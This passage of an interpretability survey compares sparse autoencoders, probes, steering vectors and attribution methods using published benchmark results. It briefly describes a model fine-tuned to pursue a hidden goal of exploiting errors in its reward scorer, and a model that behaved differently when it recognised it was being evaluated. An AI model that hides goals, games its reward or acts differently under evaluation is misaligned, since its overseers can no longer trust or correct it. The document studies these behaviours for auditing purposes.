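| SAE trained on | Tested on | Active entries per token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of data, but only by about six percentage points. The difference was much larger for the concept of refusal. Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, then tried to rebuild it from a few dictionary entries. They needed more than 32 entries from the web-text SAE to do better than a single entry from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's most relevant entries activated at the end of harmful or harmless requests. Among the top three from the web-text SAE, one activated mostly at the end of the assistant's replies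 and another on newlines, often in text about chemistry.

They suggest that the web-text SAE has no good entry for refusal because harmful requests are rare in web text. An entry for a rare feature does little to reduce the average error. If a feature has strength 2 when it is active, leaving it out adds a squared error of 4 each time. An entry for it lowers the average error by 0.2 if the feature is active on one token in 20, but by only 0.004 if it is active on one in 1,000. With a limited number of entries, training will favour the common feature. Korznikov and colleagues found the same bias in tests on artificial data.

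The reference sample mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations. An SAE trained on the base model's activations (from before it was tuned for conversation) on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on web text. An SAE trained on just 100 million tokens of user instructions also reconstructed the direction better than the web-text SAE, so the chat SAE's advantage didn't come from more data.

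Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model and trained only one SAE per dataset. SAEs also differ between random seeds, as *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* notes, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A reference sample can probably also be too narrow. One of the team guesses, in a comment on the post, that an SAE trained only on refusals would split them into many inconveniently specific entries.

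*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using two billion tokens of general text for each. Moving from general text to chat data increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to its chat version added another 2% to 3%. They conclude that the SAEs transfer well. The loss was minimal on the Qwen2.5 models, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If so, a model's training data also affects how well a tool fitted on one sample works on another.

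However, these are averages over all tokens, so good overall reconstruction on chat data doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has a clear entry for the concept an analyst needs. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues also tried to rebuild the refusal direction from entries of the SAE trained on the base model. Even the 64 most relevant entries, selected using the chat model's activations, gave a cosine similarity of only 0.51, which leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. They point out that a better selection method might improve this.

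### Probes and steering vectors on new datasets

A probe can learn accidental properties of its training examples along with the concept. Suppose we train a probe to detect whether a question is answerable, using activations whose first number represents answerability and whose second represents length. In the training data, answerable questions are long, with activations of (1, 2), and unanswerable ones are short, with activations of (−1, −2). A probe that uses the difference between the two averages as its direction, (2, 4), classifies every training example correctly. In a new dataset where the answerable questions are short, their activations are (1, −2). The probe gives them a score of 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and classifies them all as unanswerable, although the model represents answerability the same way as before.

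In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues studied answerability in Gemma 2, using a range of datasets, some of which they built. Probes on the residual stream did better than SAE features on data from the same domain. The SAE features transferred inconsistently to other domains, so a feature that detects unanswerable questions in one dataset may not represent answerability in general. Korznikov and colleagues cite this study, together with 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks.

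Steering vectors raise a different problem, because a vector can work on every dataset without being specific to the requests it is meant to affect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance. The directions differed geometrically, but steering along any of them had similar effects. Stronger steering made the model refuse more prompts across datasets, including benign ones. An analyst who tested such a vector only on harmful prompts from a new dataset would see a high refusal rate and might conclude that the vector generalises well. Testing it on benign prompts too would show that it increases refusal whether or not the request is harmful.

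### Testing on data that match the intended use

These results support fitting a tool on one distribution of data and evaluating it on another that matches the intended use. For a probe meant to monitor customer conversations, for example, the test has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of real conversations, and set it aside before fitting anything. Include cases where the property is absent and cases that differ in length, topic and style.
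2. Fit the probe on the available training data, such as a public dataset, and measure its accuracy on held-out examples from the same source.
3. Measure its accuracy on the conversations without changing the probe or its threshold.
4. If accuracy drops, fit a second probe on part of the conversations and test it on the rest.

If the second probe succeeds, the model's activations contain the information, and the original training data were the problem. If it also fails, the analyst should check the labels before concluding that the model lacks the information. The same procedure works for an SAE feature, with its activation in place of the probe's output. For a steering vector, the analyst compares the change in behaviour on prompts the vector should affect with the change on prompts it should not.

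The test could also have exposed the labelling problem in Othello-GPT. A linear probe for "black" fitted on one player's moves is nearly perfect on those moves but gets most disc colours wrong on the other player's. This far-below-chance accuracy is more informative than the 75% from mixing all the moves, because it shows that the probe found a real signal whose sign depends on whose turn it is.

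## How the user's question decides between methods

Analysts use interpretability methods for at least six purposes, and a method can work well for one and badly for another on the same model. For example, a probe that reliably detects references to baseball may be useless for making the model write about baseball. The analyst therefore has to decide on the purpose before choosing a test.

### Six aims

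| Aim | Example question | What counts as success | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one output | Why did the model reject this loan? | Changing the inputs the explanation names changes the output as predicted | Changing random inputs |
| Locate a mechanism | Which components work out who received the book? | Altering the components changes the behaviour, and keeping only them preserves it | Random sets of the same size |
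| Detect a known property | Is this user asking for help with a crime? | Few misses and few false alarms on data like those in use | A linear probe, or asking a language model |
| Change a behaviour | How can we stop the model flattering users? | The behaviour changes, and the answers stay fluent and relevant | A prompt |
| Discover something unsuspected | Does the model have a goal nobody knows about? | The analyst finds something nobody had named, and new data confirm it | Reading the model's outputs |
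| Find a fault in the training data | Has the model learned a shortcut? | The analyst identifies the fault, and correcting the data removes its effect | Inspecting the data |

A good average score doesn't guarantee success at any of these. Suppose a detector catches 95% of criminal requests and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests are criminal, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 16% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if each alarm triggers a second automatic check, but not if each alarm suspends an account.

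### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering, using the same concepts and models for both. It covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer sampled from published labels of SAE features. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 texts, half of which expressed it.

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The test included difficult negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

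For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

where c, i and f are the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but if any rating is 0 the score is 0. A method can't succeed by making the model repeat "baseball" and ignore the question.

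The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, the feature that supplied the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, a feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
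| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. Using the training texts to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. Integrated gradients, which analysts normally use to explain single outputs, detected concepts worse than chance.

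The probe may steer poorly because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Suppose the model stores a concept's strength s and an unrelated property n as the activation (s + n, n). A probe with direction (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because (s + n) − n = s. Adding (1, −1) to the activation gives (s + n + 1, n − 1), which raises s by 2 but also lowers n by 1. If n has the same average with and without the concept, the difference between the two average activations points along (1, 0), and adding (1, 0) changes only s.

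In the detection task, a classifier that only counts words scored within 0.03 of the best methods, so much of the task doesn't require access to activations. A detector could also raise its score by recognising the writer's style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives. The difficult negatives partly guard against this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

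Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on one layer of the smaller model but fell far behind on the larger model. With every method, stronger steering also made the model follow the instructions less well, so an analyst who reports only how often the concept appears will overrate large steering vectors.

### Better labels for SAE features

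The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage if their labels are wrong. A supervised method learns whatever the label describes, while an SAE feature is learned first and then has to match a description that a language model wrote for it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore labelled SAE features in Gemma 2 with human-made categories. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users attach tags such as "baseball" to their questions. The procedure has four steps:

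1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a feature is active.
2. Predict that a tag applies when this share exceeds a threshold, and choose the threshold that best matches the real tags.
3. Discard tags with too few posts and features with little influence on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

SAE steering with features chosen this way came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Their objection matters when judging how well SAEs represent concepts, but a user who wants an answer about baseball is still better off writing a prompt.

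The procedure keeps the concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, whereas the supervised methods in AxBench were tested on every concept on the list. The result therefore doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards any concept a user might choose. The two studies are compatible if an SAE has some features that steer well but a user with a fixed concept in mind often can't find one for it.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

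For detection, an analyst can also train a classifier, called an SAE probe, on the strengths of several SAE features. Analysts hope that a classifier trained on a few meaningful features will overfit less than one trained on thousands of raw activation values, especially when labelled examples are scarce.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They included difficult conditions, namely few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels and a change of distribution between training and test. SAE probes performed best on some datasets. The team then compared a toolkit of ordinary classifiers with the same toolkit plus SAE probes, choosing the method for each dataset by validation score. Adding SAE probes did not consistently improve performance.

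Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar outcome in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in user requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Linear probes on raw activations worked very well. Probes restricted to a few SAE features could fit the training distribution but generalised worse. Using SAEs adapted to chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority.

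The mathematics suggests where an SAE probe can lose information. Let x be the activation, z_i the strength of SAE feature i, d_i its direction and e the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Leaving out constants, a linear probe with direction w computes

$$w\cdot x = \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot e$$

A probe on all the SAE features can reproduce the sum but not the last term. A probe on only five features also loses the contributions of all the others. If harmful intent is spread over fifty equally important features, five carry a tenth of the sum. Restricting the probe to a few features helps only when the discarded features contain mostly noise.

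These results concern properties that the analyst already has labels for. With labels, a linear probe takes less compute to train than an SAE and has usually been at least as accurate, so it makes sense to try the probe first.

### Locating components and variables

Finding where a model computes something requires different tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this purpose, has two parts. In the first, a method has to find a circuit and is scored on how well the connections it chooses preserve the model's behaviour when the rest are disabled. In the second, it has to find where the model stores a given intermediate variable, such as the carried digit in an addition.

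To test a proposed location for the carried digit, an analyst can run the model on 17 + 25, where the units carry a 1, and on 12 + 25, where they don't. The analyst then copies the contents of the location from the first run into the second. If the location holds only the carried digit, the model should answer 47 instead of 37, because the tens gain 1 and the units stay at 7. An answer of 42, the sum in the first run, would mean the location holds more than the carried digit.

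Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap from examples of the correct result, did best at finding variables. SAE features did no better at this second task than the raw coordinates of the activations. Attribution patching is therefore a reasonable way to search for a circuit, but its success there doesn't mean it can isolate a variable inside one component.

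After locating components, the analyst has to describe what they do, and agreement with earlier descriptions is weak evidence of success. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six published circuits with 8 to 64 components each. The agent could inspect attention, patch activations and write new prompts, and its descriptions often matched those of the original researchers. But a simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of experimental results in one pass did about as well, so being able to design experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage.

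Haklay and colleagues found two reasons to distrust the matches. First, Claude had memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. Second, the published descriptions could be inaccurate. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but that token received the head's highest attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. The label describes a real tendency but misidentifies the head's main target in most of those texts.

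One proposed alternative is to test whether components with the same description are interchangeable in the model. This test needs no human answer key, but interchangeable components could still share the same wrong description.

### Discovering unknown concepts

The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this explains the conflicting evidence. The disappointing results come mostly from detecting or steering towards a concept the user has already named, while the encouraging ones come from listing concepts the user had not thought of, such as what distinguishes popular headlines from unpopular ones.

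AxBench gives this argument some indirect support. The supervised methods beat the SAE features, but they needed a list of concepts to learn, and Wu and colleagues took that list from the SAEs. In practice, a user can find a candidate concept with an SAE, collect labelled examples of it, and train a probe or a steering vector. Wu and colleagues also regard the two approaches as complementary.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tests the argument more directly. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model and its training data, and all three found the goal, using techniques that included SAEs, searches of the data and ordinary conversation with the model. The fourth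 team could only query the model and did not find the goal.

The experiment shows that SAEs can contribute to a discovery, but not that they were necessary, because the successful teams also had the training data. A fairer test would give two groups of teams the same data and model access and provide SAEs to only one group. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI agents that investigate models, in which tools for reading activations brought no clear gains over questioning the model. Those tools were not SAEs, but the study shows that access to a model's internals doesn't necessarily help an investigator.

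A large dictionary also produces many false leads. If an analyst tests 16,000 features for a link with some outcome and accepts anything significant at the 5% level, about 800 will pass by chance. Each candidate therefore needs a test on data not used in the search. Failing to find a feature is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since SAEs can miss rare concepts, as the web-text SAE did with refusal. SAEs are better suited to suggesting that a model has a property than to ruling one out.

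### Faults in the training data

An image classifier may learn a shortcut, such as recognising a disease by a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays. If a radiologist suspects the mark, a heat map can show whether the model attends to it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder case, where the user doesn't know what the shortcut might be.

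"Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation" tested heat maps, explanations based on human-defined concepts, and rankings of the training examples. It added artefacts to training images so that the artefact predicted the class, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on it. The methods were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user didn't know about the artefact, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

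A heat map shows where the evidence is, but not which property of it matters. If a classifier recognises a dog breed by the blur in the background, a correct heat map highlights the background, and the user may wrongly conclude that the model relies on grass or trees.

Rankings of training examples approach the problem from the data. TracIn, one method that Barez and colleagues describe, estimates how much each training example lowered the loss on a test case. If η is the learning rate, z a training example and z′ the test case, one training step on z changes the loss L on z′ by approximately

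$$\Delta L(z') \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(z')\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

With gradients of (1, 1) and (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the step lowers the loss by about 0.3. TracIn adds up such estimates over saved checkpoints from training. Like attribution patching, it assumes that a gradient predicts the effect of a finite change. The datamodels method avoids gradient estimates by training many models on random subsets of the data. It then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its subset. This takes much more compute than TracIn.

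Both methods work best when the user already has a suspicious prediction to trace. They return a list of influential examples, and the user has to notice what the examples share. If the top twenty pictures all show spaniels on grass with blurred backgrounds, the ranking doesn't show which of these features the model learned from. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs could help expose spurious correlations and poor datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results.

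Once the user suspects a particular cue, a direct test is more informative than another heat map. The user can add the hospital's mark to X-rays from other hospitals, remove it from the hospital's own X-rays, and measure how often the diagnosis changes. If the model relies on the mark, the user can correct the data, retrain the model, and repeat the test to see whether the fault is gone.

### Long outputs

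Explaining one output is fairly simple when the output is a class or a single word. But a language model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a wrong answer, and the analyst has to choose which tokens to explain.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, find the first token where the text goes wrong, then ask why the model scored it above a token that would have kept the text correct. They use a version of LRP to divide the difference between the two tokens' scores among the earlier tokens. Earlier tokens with positive attributions pushed the model towards the error, and those with negative attributions pushed it towards the correct alternative.

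Researchers collected failures on four benchmarks by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Four language models proposed which token in each failure was the first wrong one, and people checked the proposals. The researchers accepted a pair of tokens, the wrong one and an alternative, only if the model had clearly preferred the wrong token and substituting the alternative led it to a correct result.

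| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step work with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The method applied to a minority of failures on every benchmark. Some errors do not begin at a single token, and some small models cannot recover even when given the right next word.

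Among the usable cases, heat maps over the earlier text showed a likely cause for most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. In one case, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after giving almost no weight to the word "commas". In a programming case, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant part of the prompt and wrote a range that began at `a` instead of the smaller of `a` and `b`.

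Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had to compute 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41, but after "1.4" it wrote 0 instead of 1. The earlier text doesn't contain the missing digit, so a heat map over the text can't show how the calculation failed. Tan and colleagues also traced relevance through the layers at each token position, which explained some more cases but not most of the difficult ones in mathematics. They suggest that explaining such errors requires analyzing individual neurons.

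Some evidence suggests that the heat maps were faithful as well as easy to read. On average, masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to make the model stop predicting the wrong token. But the researchers themselves judged whether a map revealed the cause of a failure, so the reported successes depend partly on how plausible the maps seemed to them.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models, which often corrected these errors, had more negative relevance scores, and they take this as evidence of genuine improvement. The total is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores divide up the model's preference for the wrong token, so their total tends to fall whenever the model comes to prefer the right one, whatever the reason. How the scores are split between the instruction and the rest of the text is more informative.

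When a model reasons over thousands of tokens, it uses its own earlier text as input, so an attribution for the final answer may stop at an intermediate result. Suppose the model writes "17 × 3 = 41" and, much later, "41 + 9 = 50". An explanation of "50" will correctly point to "41", but the error is in the multiplication. The analyst then has to repeat the attribution for "41", and a long solution may require many such steps.

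Sampling also complicates the analysis, because changing an early sentence can change everything after it. An analyst can handle this by generating many continuations with and without the sentence. If 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer with the sentence and 30 of 100 do without it, the sentence raises the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure the importance of reasoning steps in a similar way in *Thought Anchors*. This method needs no access to activations and captures effects that pass through the later text, but it requires many long runs.

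Tan and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2, and left the study of errors that build up over several steps for future work. Computing time is another limit, since doubling the text from 754 to 1,508 tokens on Qwen3-8B increased the time to trace relevance between layers from 3.0 to 13.3 seconds.

Reading the model's written reasoning takes much less work, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may not match the computation behind the answer. An analyst can check this directly by changing a statement in the reasoning and letting the model continue. For example, a model might write "the patient is allergic to penicillin, so I will choose another drug." If it still avoids penicillin after the analyst deletes every mention of the allergy from the text, the stated reason was not essential to the choice.

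### Published guides to choosing a method

The guide *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) starts with the person who needs the explanation, then moves on to what to explain and how to present it. It divides these people into developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients.

The recommended method depends on what each group knows and wants to do. Circuits, SAEs and attributions are recommended for developers, who can use technical detail to correct the model. Doctors, auditors and patients are better served by counterfactuals, which show how a change in the input would lead to a different decision. A rejected loan applicant can act on "you would have been accepted with £2,000 less debt" more easily than on a list of scores. But an explanation can suit its audience and still be wrong, so a developer may need to check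 whether the model would accept the applicant with £2,000 less debt.

Barez and colleagues suggest methods according to the application. They suggest probes, SAEs and circuit analysis for monitoring a model while it runs, and behavioural tests, probes and automated investigators for auditing it before release. They list steering vectors and prompts for steering, and data attribution and filtering for faults acquired in training. They also set priorities for each use, such as low compute use for steering and a high detection rate for auditing.

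The AxBench results suggest trying a prompt first for steering, and testing a steering vector if prompts fail. Barez and colleagues note that prompts can lose their effect in long conversations and that attackers can circumvent them. For monitoring, the results on SAE probes favour starting with a linear probe.

The tables in the two guides have no column for architecture. An analyst following them would choose the same attribution method for a dense transformer and an MoE model, although expert switching can make the method's estimates wrong. The analyst can use either guide to draw up a shortlist, but still has to check each method's assumptions against the model.

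### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Barez and colleagues also describe a disagreement about how much understanding researchers should seek. The pragmatic position, which they associate with Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is to choose a measurable test task that resembles an important future problem and use whatever works on it. On this view, if a prompt or a linear probe works, researchers don't need a more elaborate method.

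Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes behaved differently when it recognised that it was being evaluated. Researchers at Anthropic found a steering vector that suppressed this recognition and used the vector to study how the model behaved without it. For this, they needed to know that the vector had no other important effects, but not how the model recognises a test. If the vector had also made the model more careless, the results would have misrepresented its normal behaviour.

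The survey attributes to Leo Gao the ambitious position that researchers should try to reverse-engineer the whole computation. The argument is that a test task covers only the situations its designers thought of, so a capable model may behave well in all of them and badly elsewhere. Similarly, a probe trained on known kinds of deception may miss a new one. On this view, only an account of everything the model computes could rule out a hidden mechanism. Gao accepts that current methods are far from this and proposes starting with lenient measures of faithfulness, then making them stricter as the methods improve.

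The two positions differ most over claims that a model lacks something. A good behavioural test is enough to show that a steering vector reduces flattery, and knowing the full mechanism would add little. But no finite set of tests can show that a model has no hidden goal, and neither can a partial mechanism. In the survey's example, researchers who examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception have learned nothing about the other 70%.

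The main objection to the ambitious programme is therefore practical. The programme's most complete results come from small models and narrow tasks, and even there explanations have needed correction. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind AxBench) found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that includes them.

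In pragmatic research, success on a test task is useful only if the task resembles the real problem. A team that plants a hidden goal through fine-tuning can measure how often auditors find it, but a goal that arises during ordinary training may leave different traces. Mechanistic work can help by showing whether the model uses similar computations for planted and natural goals. The simplest method that passes a realistic test is usually the better choice for a user who has to decide now, provided the user doesn't treat the result as proof that nothing else is wrong.
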